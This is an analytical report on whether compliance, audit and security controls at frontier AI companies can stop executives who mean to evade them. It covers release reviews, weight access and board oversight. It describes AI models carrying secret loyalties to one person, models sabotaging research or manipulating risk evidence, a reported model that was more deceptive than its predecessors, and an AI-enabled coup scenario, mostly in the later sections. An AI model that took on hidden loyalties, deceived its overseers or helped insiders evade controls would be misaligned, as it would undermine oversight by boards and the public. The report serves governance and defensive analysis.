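# Can Internal Compliance Functions at AI Companies Stop Senior Insiders Who Intend to Evade Them?

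## Compliance functions, senior insiders and what there is to evade

A compliance function is the staff and procedures a company uses to make sure it follows the law and its own rules. Banks, drug makers and arms exporters have had them for decades, and the companies that develop the most capable AI models now depend on similar arrangements. They publish safety frameworks, which are policies that specify which safeguards a model's capabilities require. They hold release reviews, in which someone must approve a model before the company deploys it. They also restrict access to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

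Such arrangements work best on people with less power than those who enforce them, but executives and founders appoint the compliance staff, set their budgets and can often rewrite the rules. It is an open question whether the arrangements still work when one of these people intends to evade them. Nearly all the hard evidence comes from other industries, chiefly cases of bribery, sanctions violations and accounting fraud.

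That evidence applies only partly to model theft. A bribe involves a payment and a counterparty who may talk, and prosecutors can punish it years later. Someone who takes a model's weights out of the company needs no payment and perhaps no accomplice, and a later conviction does not recover the copies. Controls that work tolerably well against bribery, because investigators eventually uncover it, may work badly against model theft.

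### What a compliance function does

One influential description of the job comes from US criminal law. When a federal court fines a company, the amount depends partly on whether the company had an effective compliance program, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) lists what such a program needs. At a minimum the company must:

- set standards and internal controls that can reasonably be expected to reduce crime;
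- have a board that knows how the program works and oversees it;
- make named senior executives responsible for the program as a whole, and give whoever runs it from day to day adequate resources, authority and direct access to the board;
- make reasonable efforts to keep people with a record of misconduct out of positions of substantial authority;
- train everyone, directors and executives included;
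- monitor and audit, and run a channel through which staff can report wrongdoing without fear of retaliation;
- reward compliance, discipline violations, and repair the program after an offense.

Under the standard, a court can still find a program effective even if it failed to prevent or detect one offense. The list also deals with crime, whereas much of what compliance staff at an AI company have to enforce is the company's own policy. Violating a safety framework may or may not be illegal, and the company's leaders can usually amend the framework.

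A compliance program that has the expected documents, training and officers but does not change conduct is usually called a paper program. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives prosecutors three questions for telling paper programs from effective ones: is the program well designed, does the company give it the resources and power to function, and does it work in practice?

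### The three lines, and who answers to whom

The standard description of where compliance sits in a company is *The Three Lines Model*, released in July 2020 by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' international professional association. It revised a scheme that was then more than twenty years old, and it divides the work of managing risk into three kinds of role under a board.

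The first line makes and delivers the product and is responsible for managing its risks. At an AI company, this means the research, engineering and product teams. The second line consists of specialists who advise, monitor and challenge those teams, and it includes compliance, risk management and information security. The third line is internal audit, which tests the company's controls and reports to the board as well as to management.

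The important boundary for controlling senior insiders is between compliance and internal audit. A chief compliance officer or chief risk officer may report straight to the board, which gives them what the IIA calls "a degree of independence", but the IIA still treats anyone who sets policies and risk limits as part of management. The chief executive is therefore the boss, directly or indirectly, of everyone in the first two lines. Internal audit is meant to stay out of management's work. Its independence depends on being accountable to the board, having unfettered access to people and data, and choosing what to examine without interference. The board is outside the chief executive's chain of command, but its members typically meet a few times a year while holding other jobs, so without independent checking they rely on what management tells them.

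According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, a new version of its Three Lines Model paper, written mainly for boards, replaced the earlier one on July 8, 2026. The new version keeps the model's core structure and still bars internal audit from taking on management decisions (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*). GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* relays the complaint that the new text drops clear examples of second-line functions and leaves unclear where information security belongs. At an AI company, information security protects the model weights, so it matters more than at most companies whether the people doing it have any independence from the engineers and executives they are guarding against.

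Internal audit is also not compulsory for every organisation. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that outsiders and auditors were then evaluating particular model capabilities and certifying information security at the leading AI developers, but found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance over governance, organisational controls or compliance with the safety frameworks. They propose that internal audit should cover these, including release decisions, the rules for overriding a control, and the protection of weights. They acknowledge that it is hard to keep auditors independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders, and warn that an audit of governance alone can miss problems in the underlying systems. Equifax, the US credit bureau that suffered a large data breach in 2017, had documented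 risk registers and incident procedures but still left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

### Controls, and the use of rank against them

A preventive control, such as requiring a second person's approval, blocks an act before it happens, while a detective control, such as a log review or an audit, reveals an act afterwards. Graduate School USA's *Preventive and Detective Controls in Federal Award Compliance*, a training text for people who handle US government grants, makes the same distinction and treats both as essential. Where money is at stake, preference has been moving towards prevention. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook that the US Congress's audit office writes for federal agencies, now puts the emphasis on preventive controls. The case for prevention is stronger still where nobody can undo the harm, because detection can then help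 only by deterring evaders, who must expect to be caught and mind the consequences.

An executive can use rank to bypass either kind of control, even one that works against ordinary staff. For example, the executive can order an exemption from the approval rule or have an engineer change what the log records. This is called management override. According to Morrow's *Achilles' heel*, it is possible because the managers who design and run the controls can also go around them.

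Accountants have long dealt with the risk that managers will override controls. *Addressing the risk of management override in an ISA (UK) audit* (2018), guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), states that this risk exists in every organisation and that totally effective controls against it are virtually impossible. Auditors must treat override as a significant fraud risk whatever they think of the managers, and must take care when raising it, because the people they raise it with are usually the ones who could do it. ICAEW also accepts that a lack of effective controls against override need not count as a significant deficiency, especially where the directors and managers are effectively the same people. That concession may be sensible for a small family firm, but it is less reassuring for a founder-led company with a dangerous product.

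### Mistakes, cut corners and evasion

A senior insider is an executive, founder or technical leader with authority over the people or systems meant to check them. US sentencing law has a near equivalent, "high-level personnel", which the U.S. Sentencing Commission defines as people with substantial control over an organisation or a substantial role in making its policy. The term includes directors, executive officers, heads of major units and people with large ownership stakes. The match is imperfect because an engineer who administers the servers holding model weights may be able to switch off logging without having any say in policy.

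The same guidelines make high-level personnel responsible for ensuring that the company has an effective program, so the people the program most needs to restrain are also responsible for it. This is one reason compliance specialists care so much about "tone at the top", meaning what leaders show, through their words and conduct, about whether the rules apply to them.

Leaders break rules in different states of mind, and the same control can work well against one and fail against another. Take a release review with one safety test outstanding:

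- A leader who makes a mistake approves the release believing that the test is finished. A checklist would have prevented it.
- A leader who cuts corners knows that the test is unfinished, has a rival's launch to worry about, and decides that it can wait a week. A stubborn colleague might be enough to stop this.
- A leader who intends to evade has planned for the checklist and the colleague. The test gets marked as complete, or the colleague gets moved to another project.

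This report is about senior insiders who intend to evade compliance functions, and the clearest outward sign of evasion is concealment. COSO, a US committee whose framework for internal control is widely used, distinguishes management override from management intervention. Managers intervene when they depart from a control for a legitimate purpose, generally in the open, and either under a policy or with disclosure to the appropriate people. They override a control when they depart from it for an illegitimate purpose, usually without documenting or disclosing it, and intend to cover it up. An executive who records that she is waiving a test and tells the board may be making a terrible decision, but she is not evading anything. Managers can easily drift into evasion, though. Several of the motives COSO lists for override are ordinary business pressures, such as a sales target or a bonus that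 depends on one, and a leader who skips a required step may be hiding it a few months later.

Statistics on corporate crime seldom make these distinctions. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* reports that federal courts sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal year 2025, 36 of them under the formula that takes culpability into account. In 24 of the 36, a person with substantial authority had taken part in the offense, condoned it or been willfully ignorant of it. Condoning an offense means knowing about it and not taking reasonable steps to stop it, while willful ignorance means failing to investigate when a reasonable person would have. The count of 24 therefore doesn't separate organisations where such a person planned the crime from those where the person only failed to stop or investigate it.

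The figure also covers only convictions. The data leave out companies that settled through deferred prosecution agreements, and two thirds of the 110 organisations had fewer than 50 employees. Only one of the 36 had an effective compliance program, but this is weak evidence about how well programs work, since a company with a good one may never come before a court. The data do show that senior involvement is common in cases that end in conviction.

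Where there is no evidence on deliberate evaders, this report has to use evidence on corner-cutting instead, and must say so each time. This is likely to make controls look better than they are, because a control that stops a manager in a hurry may still fail against one who has prepared to evade it. Failures are more informative, since a control that can't stop the hurried manager will hardly stop the prepared one.

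### The acts at stake

Five kinds of act matter most at an AI company, and they differ in the traces they leave.

**Releasing a model without the required review.** Outsiders can see a public release but not that the review was missing. If the company uses the model only internally, they may see neither the model's use nor the missing review. Gomez and colleagues note that current external checks largely do not cover internal use of models before release.

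**Misreporting test results to the board or a regulator** is the form of evasion most like accounting fraud. It leaves a document that someone can compare with the raw results, if those results survive and that person has access to them.

A leader might **give unauthorised access to model weights** to a rival, a foreign government or their own next venture. The harm may be complete once the weights are copied.

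**Building a secret loyalty into a model.** A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI model to serve one person's or group's interests. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought research report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, considers leaders of AI projects the greatest risk. In its central scenario, a chief executive has replaced employees with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation then does the same to its successors, and no other human needs to know. The scenario assumes AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025, although researchers had by then built demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Forethought recommends security that holds even against senior executives. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power,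 but argues that no single leader could remove certain others, including government oversight.

A senior insider may try to **break export controls or sanctions**. Export controls restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, and sanctions ban dealings with listed countries, companies or people. The record from other industries applies most directly to these violations, because there is normally a customer, a payment and an outside agency with powers to investigate. Under a settlement, an outside monitor may also check the company's compliance for a set period.

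By contrast, there is no body of past corporate cases involving secret loyalties, so any conclusion about them has to rest on reasoning about which controls a leader could influence.

### What it takes to stop an evasion

A company can stop an evasion in two ways. Either a control blocks the act, or someone notices it, reports it to a person with power over the evader, and that person acts before the harm is done. Noticing, reporting and acting form a chain, and the chain is worth nothing unless every link holds. In symbols, the chance of stopping an evasion is

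b + (1 − b) × n × r × a

where b is the chance that a control blocks the act, n the chance that someone notices an act that was not blocked, r the chance that a person who has noticed reports it to someone with power over the evader, and a the chance that this person then acts in time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that b is 0.3 and each of the other three is 0.7. The chain then works about one time in three (0.343), and the company stops 54% of evasions. If r drops to zero, the figure falls to 30%, however good the logs and however resolute the board.

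Rates measured on ordinary employees do not apply to senior insiders, because rank can lower all four numbers at once. The same executive may be able to grant exemptions, limit what the logs record, decide the careers of potential witnesses and choose what the board hears. The value of a also depends heavily on the act. A false test report may sit for weeks before anyone relies on it, which leaves time to intervene. When an insider copies model weights, there may be only minutes to intervene, so stopping the act depends almost entirely on b.

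A hypothetical case shows how one failed safeguard can defeat the others. A company requires two approvals before anyone copies weights off its servers. Its technology chief, who has promised a copy to an outside investor, tells the engineer in charge of approvals that a backup test needs a temporary exemption, and the engineer grants it. The next morning a security analyst spots the transfer in the logs and reports it to the head of security within the hour, as the procedure requires. The head of security, who works for the technology chief, asks her about it, is told about the backup test and closes the ticket. The directors would have suspended her that day and could have tried to stop further transfers, but nobody tells them. The first copy left the building overnight, so even a call to the board that morning would have been too late to stop it. The engineer had the last chance to do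 so, by refusing the exemption.

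## Safety and security controls at AI companies, and how leaders can get round them

A chief technology officer would have to deceive colleagues to take model weights out of the company, but a chief executive may be able to release a risky model without deceiving anyone, because at both OpenAI and Anthropic the chief executive makes or shares the final decision on release. A chief executive has reason to evade the release review mainly when honest test results would make the release hard to defend, or when another body could stop it. How well the review constrains a chief executive therefore depends on who gathers the evidence, who decides, and who appointed them.

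### Release reviews at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, bases its decisions on Risk Reports. These cover what its models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. The procedure comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026:

1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
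2. Other employees comment on the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. Together they decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what follows for development and deployment.
4. They then send the report, their decisions and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board.

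The Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer approves development and deployment decisions, oversees the resources for the work, receives reports of violations and interprets the policy. The policy contains no rule on who appoints or removes the officer. If the chief executive does, as is usual for senior staff, requiring the officer's approval as well as the chief executive's offers little protection against the chief executive.

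The board and the trust normally learn of a decision after these two people have made it. Both bodies must explicitly approve a decision only when marginal risk, the danger a company's own models add to what competitors' models already pose, plays a major role in the case for going ahead. Since the officer interprets the policy, the officer probably judges whether this exception applies.

Outside review is compulsory only when the model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each declare that a report leaves out that much. This is better than leaving the decision to one person, because a chief executive can't avoid the review just by staying silent. The trust can also request an outside review at other times, and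 the reviewers need its approval.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with every release. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to do so after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic makes that determination itself, so outsiders may hear of a dangerous internal model only after staff have been using it for some time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on a review before internal deployment, which provides an earlier check, though still an internal one.

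The policy would make it harder to falsify a Risk Report, because at least 200 employees must receive the final version without redactions and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. If a leader misstated a test result, any recipient who knew the real one could report it. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted version. Anthropic attributes the change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. That is a reasonable security argument, but fewer people could now notice a false statement.

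### Release reviews at OpenAI

OpenAI's procedure is in an appendix to version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets its legal duties, still refers readers to that appendix for details of deployment decisions. The procedure may soon change, because OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

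OpenAI staff compile evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, then reviews the evidence. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions for release.

The advisory group sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. It also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, because under the framework the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". A chief executive who expects unwelcome advice can therefore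 lawfully replace the advisers when their terms end or proceed without their advice.

The only people in this sequence who do not work for the chief executive are the directors on the board's Safety and Security Committee. They can review decisions, demand reports and information, and reverse a decision where necessary. Sam Altman, the chief executive, used to sit on the committee. He had left by September 2024, when OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would become chair, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. That was an improvement, because the committee's job is to check his decisions. But OpenAI has not committed in the framework to submitting each release to the committee in advance, so the directors can intervene in time only if they know a decision is coming and have reason to doubt it.

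Executives also control the teams that produce the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if OpenAI is right, leaders can normally move, merge or shrink such a team without breaking any rule in their company's safety framework.

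Controls at release also come late, because a model can do damage while the company is still training it or using it internally. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still writing a framework for this at the time.

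### What twelve companies have put in writing

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published safety frameworks, but with less detail about who decides. The fullest comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It reports that Google DeepMind refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. Meta mentions a specific leadership team and gives fairly clear criteria for going ahead or stopping, while xAI leaves its decision procedure vague.

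The researchers, all at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which they took from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored the governance criteria, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency across companies. The overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

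The two criteria that matter most for controlling senior insiders are whether internal audit helps manage AI risk and whether a board committee oversees that risk.

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% | 10% or less |
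| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 0% | 10% or less |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. It subjects its framework to independent internal audit, but it is unclear whether the auditors examine the risks or only check that staff followed the procedure. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and the South Korean internet company Naver scored above 10% for board committees. Naver's framework is unusual in giving the final decision to the board or its risk management committee.

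OpenAI's scores, 90% for the board committee and 0% for internal audit, are the most relevant here. A committee that can reverse decisions but has no auditors of its own may be enough when the chief executive is honest and mistaken, but it is poorly suited to catching one who conceals something.

The scores measure written commitments, not conduct. Large listed companies like Meta and Amazon have internal auditors for their accounts, so their zeros mean only that their safety frameworks give those auditors no role. A company can also look better on paper than in practice. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that usually reports test results, after committing in its framework to share those results. The study has other weaknesses: the scoring involves judgement, SaferAI had helped write the framework of one of the companies, G42,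 and the scores for Anthropic relate to version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

### When a model skips the review

OpenAI and its partner Microsoft used to have a joint deployment safety board, which was supposed to review new models before release. Two known cases in which a model was released, or nearly released, without the board's review happened before OpenAI's directors briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023.

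The first rests on sworn testimony from Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. In the testimony, shown at a trial in May 2026, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a model to skip the deployment safety board, and that this was untrue. The trial concerned a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, over the company's turn away from its non-profit origins. OpenAI won, but the verdict neither confirms nor refutes Murati's account because the lawsuit was about a different issue.

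If her account is accurate, Altman's statement was false, but her account doesn't show whether he lied deliberately, which would be evasion, or whether there was a misunderstanding with a lawyer. Whoever grants an exemption should send it in writing directly to the review body, so that nobody has to rely on an executive's word. This simple safeguard works against both lies and misunderstandings, and fails only if the executive can also pressure the lawyer.

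This kind of exemption matters because every release review starts with a decision about whether the review applies. OpenAI's framework covers deployments that are "in scope". Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it judges a model to be significantly more capable than earlier ones. A leader who controls this initial decision can avoid the review instead of having to influence it.

In the second episode, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the deployment safety board's approval. This is weaker evidence about OpenAI's own executives, because Microsoft ran the test. But it shows that a board shared by two companies can't stop one of them from using a model it already has on its servers. A limited trial also attracts much less attention than a launch.

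More recently, a review at OpenAI seems to have worked. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than earlier models and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A few weeks before, OpenAI had announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels in its framework.

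The decision is good evidence that bad test results can reach OpenAI's leaders, and that those leaders will sometimes give up a planned launch in response. This suggests that the process is not entirely a paper program. OpenAI also described its safeguards at length in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, and says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

But the case doesn't test the review against a determined leader. Under the published procedure, the final decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated, so the model was withheld with leadership's agreement. Nobody had to overrule the chief executive, and no one is known to have hidden results. The commercial loss was also limited, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). Such cases are also a biased sample, because a company has more reason to publicise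 a release it stopped for safety reasons than one that went ahead despite a failed test.

### Changing the rule instead of breaking it

Leaders who find a safety rule inconvenient can often amend it instead of evading it. The clearest example is Anthropic's rewrite of its policy on February 24, 2026.

Until version 3.0, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opens with that wording, which implied that the company would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0 dropped that implied promise and turned several of the toughest requirements, including security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry.

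Anthropic's main reason for changing the policy was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on every developer, so a pause by one company could leave the least careful companies to set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports a further argument about incentives. Under the old policy, crossing a capability threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a motive not to declare that a model had crossed it.

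The second reason matters for evasion because a very burdensome rule gives leaders a motive to fudge the measurement, and a less burdensome one may produce more honest reports. But the same reasoning would justify weakening almost any demanding rule, so a company that relies on it should offer something in exchange. Anthropic offered Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, though the goals are not binding.

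Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, reacted rather negatively to Anthropic's policy change at first but became more positive after studying the details. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a promise it would not honour. They also noted that the old pledge was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They criticised the new policy's accountability, since Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and said the company could have required board approval to deploy any model above a certain capability level.

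Anthropic was open about the rewrite. It published the new text, explained its reasons and kept its existing safeguards in place. It also still commits to delaying development in certain situations, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own. But the February rewrite left compliance staff with a weaker public promise to cite when they object to a dangerous deployment.

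Anthropic's process for changing its safety framework protects better against a chief executive acting alone than OpenAI's does. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board must approve them in consultation with the trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation to leadership on proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, as it does for other decisions. The board committee could presumably reverse a change, but does not have to approve it. Neither company commits to a waiting period, and Anthropic promises only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

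OpenAI's framework also says that OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model at the same danger level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Requiring public acknowledgement is sensible because it distinguishes this exception from one made in secret.

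Not every company explains changes to its safety framework as Anthropic did. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and found weaker wording with no clear justification. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind made some of its danger thresholds less specific, for instance by removing a numerical example of a substantial acceleration of AI research. Some of these edits may reflect lessons learned, but outsiders cannot tell which.

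A company can also respond to a small violation by loosening the requirement it missed. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In October 2024, it disclosed this in the policy history on its website (Anthropic, 2026) and extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. Anthropic was open about the change, and the longer interval was probably wise. The case also shows why a record of past versions is useful to anyone checking a company's conduct.

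The law limits this freedom only a little. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own published framework, but the developer writes that framework, and it remains unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI and Anthropic also each keep a separate document for their legal obligations, which may let them loosen the voluntary policy without changing the legal one.

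### Access to model weights

Companies rely on three main controls to protect model weights:

- Multi-party authorisation: nobody can get access alone, because at least one other person has to approve the request.
- Logging: the system records who had access, when, and what they did with it.
- Compartments: staff can reach only the data and systems that their own work requires.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval and detailed logging for unreleased weights, along with encryption and continuous monitoring. OpenAI also screens employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity inside the company, and by default restricts what can leave the environments where its models run.

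In October 2024, Anthropic published a longer list of plans, which it called non-binding. It planned to replace permanent high-level access to the model weights with temporary access that required a written justification, another employee's approval and a hardware security device. It also planned to store security logs centrally, divide information into several clearance levels, and place fake model weights on its systems to detect anyone who accessed them. An Executive Risk Council, sponsored by the company's leadership, would oversee the security programs.

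These controls are a serious obstacle to an ordinary employee, but their value against a senior insider depends on details that the companies have not published. The most important detail is whether the person who approves a request or reads the logs depends on the requester for a job. A council of executives may supervise the security of ordinary staff well but be badly placed to supervise its own members.

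Anthropic has publicly acknowledged that its ASL-3 Security Standard, the security measures it adopted for models able to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons, does not cover some insiders. On May 14, 2025, in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders and insiders under the control of a state from the standard's scope. Previously the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

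Anthropic argued that the risks in question did not justify protection against either group. With weapons, it worried that large numbers of people might use a model without safeguards. This was more likely to result from someone finding a general way round the safeguards than from someone stealing the weights. Only a small number of employees might be capable of such a theft, so the company thought they did not significantly affect the level of risk. With models that can do AI research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the models themselves, which requires no theft.

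This reasoning is stronger for weapons than for other acts a senior insider might commit. An executive who wants to give the weights to a foreign government, or use them for a private venture, needs only one copy and has no interest in spreading it. The small number of capable employees also offers limited reassurance, because technical leaders are likely to be among them.

Version 3.4, from July 2026, does not restore the protection. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 measures, but the policy's list of changes still includes the 2025 exclusion, and no later entry reverses it. The current version adds a recommendation for the industry. Once AI systems can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, developers should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic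 expects this to require rules on how staff may use the models, backed by controls or monitoring that restrict everyone's ability to get round them, "up to and including the company's CEO".

Few companies have written anything this direct about their own chief executive. But it is a recommendation, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally and unconditionally.

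On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold tied to the recommendation. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before the announcement, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain. By its own standards, Anthropic has reached the stage at which controls ought to bind the chief executive.

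OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that its approach to models at the Critical level will need to withstand malicious actors both inside and outside the company. Astra reached that level in September 2026.

### Secret loyalties and the defences against them

Instead of copying a model's weights, someone who can alter the model during training might misuse their access to build a secret loyalty into it.

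Forethought argues that AI companies need security that holds against senior executives, because executives are well placed to make a model disloyal. A foreign hacker would have to break in, learn how the training works and leave no trace, whereas an executive already has authorised access and staff who follow instructions. Security that keeps out every hacker but exempts the leadership would therefore miss the most likely culprits. The damage would also be hard to repair later, because a disloyal model might help to test its successors.

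Employees are a natural safeguard because a plan that needs many engineers gives each of them a chance to refuse or tell others about it. The more research a company automates, the more it has to replace that safeguard with deliberate controls. The main proposals are to require several people to approve changes to training, keep complete records of training, and have people who did not build a model search it for hidden goals.

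Anthropic has made part of this program its own plan, separate from its recommendations to the industry. It says that at the automated-research threshold it will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders, and training that does not fit its public constitution. The constitution sets out how Anthropic's models should behave. Searching for training that does not fit it comes close to a direct check for secret loyalties, because the published text would not include loyalty to one person. Anthropic also plans systematic tests of its models' behaviour, including attempts to fool its own auditing methods.

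Such a search is a detective control, so it shares the weaknesses of the chain described earlier. Someone has to receive the alert, and Anthropic's policy does not specify who does when the alert concerns the chief executive. Using AI to guard AI creates a further difficulty, because a search tool built on a model with a secret loyalty could overlook what it was supposed to find. Anthropic warns that, at this level of capability, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the evidence.

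In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, where someone gives a model harmful goals, was low. METR, an outside evaluator, has reviewed the part of the report on misalignment, but Anthropic still controls most of the evidence.

Detection is nevertheless more useful against a disloyal model than against theft, because the model may do no harm until it has an opportunity to act, perhaps months after training. An audit before then could prevent the damage, provided the auditors can see the training records as well as the finished model, and can report their findings to the board without asking the chief executive first.

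## How executives got round compliance in bribery and sanctions cases

Prosecutors have documented many cases in which executives evaded compliance to pay bribes or trade with sanctioned countries. A company that settles such a case usually has to accept a statement of facts, which describes who approved what, who objected and what happened to the objection. But the company's lawyers help negotiate the wording, which may place more blame on people who have already left. The statements also cover only evasions that came to light, so although they show how executives get round controls, they can't be used to estimate how often controls stop them.

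### Who pays bribes, and through whom

The main statistical study is the OECD's *Foreign Bribery Report* (2014). The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that oversees an international convention against bribing foreign officials. The report aimed to cover every foreign bribery case that had ended in a sanction between February 15, 1999, when the convention took effect, and June 1, 2014. It found 427 cases in 17 countries, against 263 individuals and 164 companies or other entities. It drew on court decisions or settlement agreements for 58% of the cases, and national authorities supplied or verified the information for another 40%.

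A "case" in this study is one sanction against one person or entity, so a single scheme can produce several cases. The study's country totals add up to 207 schemes, of which the United States sanctioned 128. The results therefore depend heavily on American enforcement and on schemes with many defendants.

The researchers recorded the rank of the people who paid the bribe, authorised it or knew of it:

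- 41% were managers;
- 12% were presidents or chief executives;
- 22% were employees below management;
- the remaining 25% were outside agents or people whose role the researchers could not establish.

Of the 75 employees whose rank is known, 53 (about 70%) were managers or chief executives. The OECD concluded from these figures that the "rogue employee" is a myth.

That conclusion is fair, but the figures are weaker evidence about senior insiders than they seem. "Management" may include the head of a small sales office with no authority over compliance staff, so the share of senior insiders is probably somewhere between 12% and 53%. The categories also don't distinguish a chief executive who ordered a bribe from one who only knew about it. The OECD presents the 53% as a share of cases, but the percentages look more like shares of the people involved, because its researchers counted each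 person separately when several took part and the percentages add up to exactly 100.

The finding on intermediaries is firmer. At least one bribe went through a third party in 304 of the 427 cases, or 71%. Another 15% of cases were unclear, and excluding them raises the share to 84%. Of these intermediaries, 41% were agents such as sales representatives, distributors and brokers. Another 35% were companies, including subsidiaries, local consultancies and offshore firms.

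An intermediary can disguise a bribe as an ordinary invoice. An executive signs a contract with a sales agent, who bills the company for services. The finance department pays because the bill matches the contract, and the agent passes part of the money to an official. The finance staff have followed the procedure, but only the executive and the agent know that the contract misstates what the payment is for. In the 55 cases with enough data, bribes averaged 10.9% of the value of the deal, which is small enough to pass for a commission.

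AI companies also work through third parties, including cloud providers, resellers and contractors. An executive who wanted to serve a customer in a sanctioned country could sell through a reseller and ask few questions. Intermediaries matter less for the theft of model weights, which an insider may be able to carry out alone.

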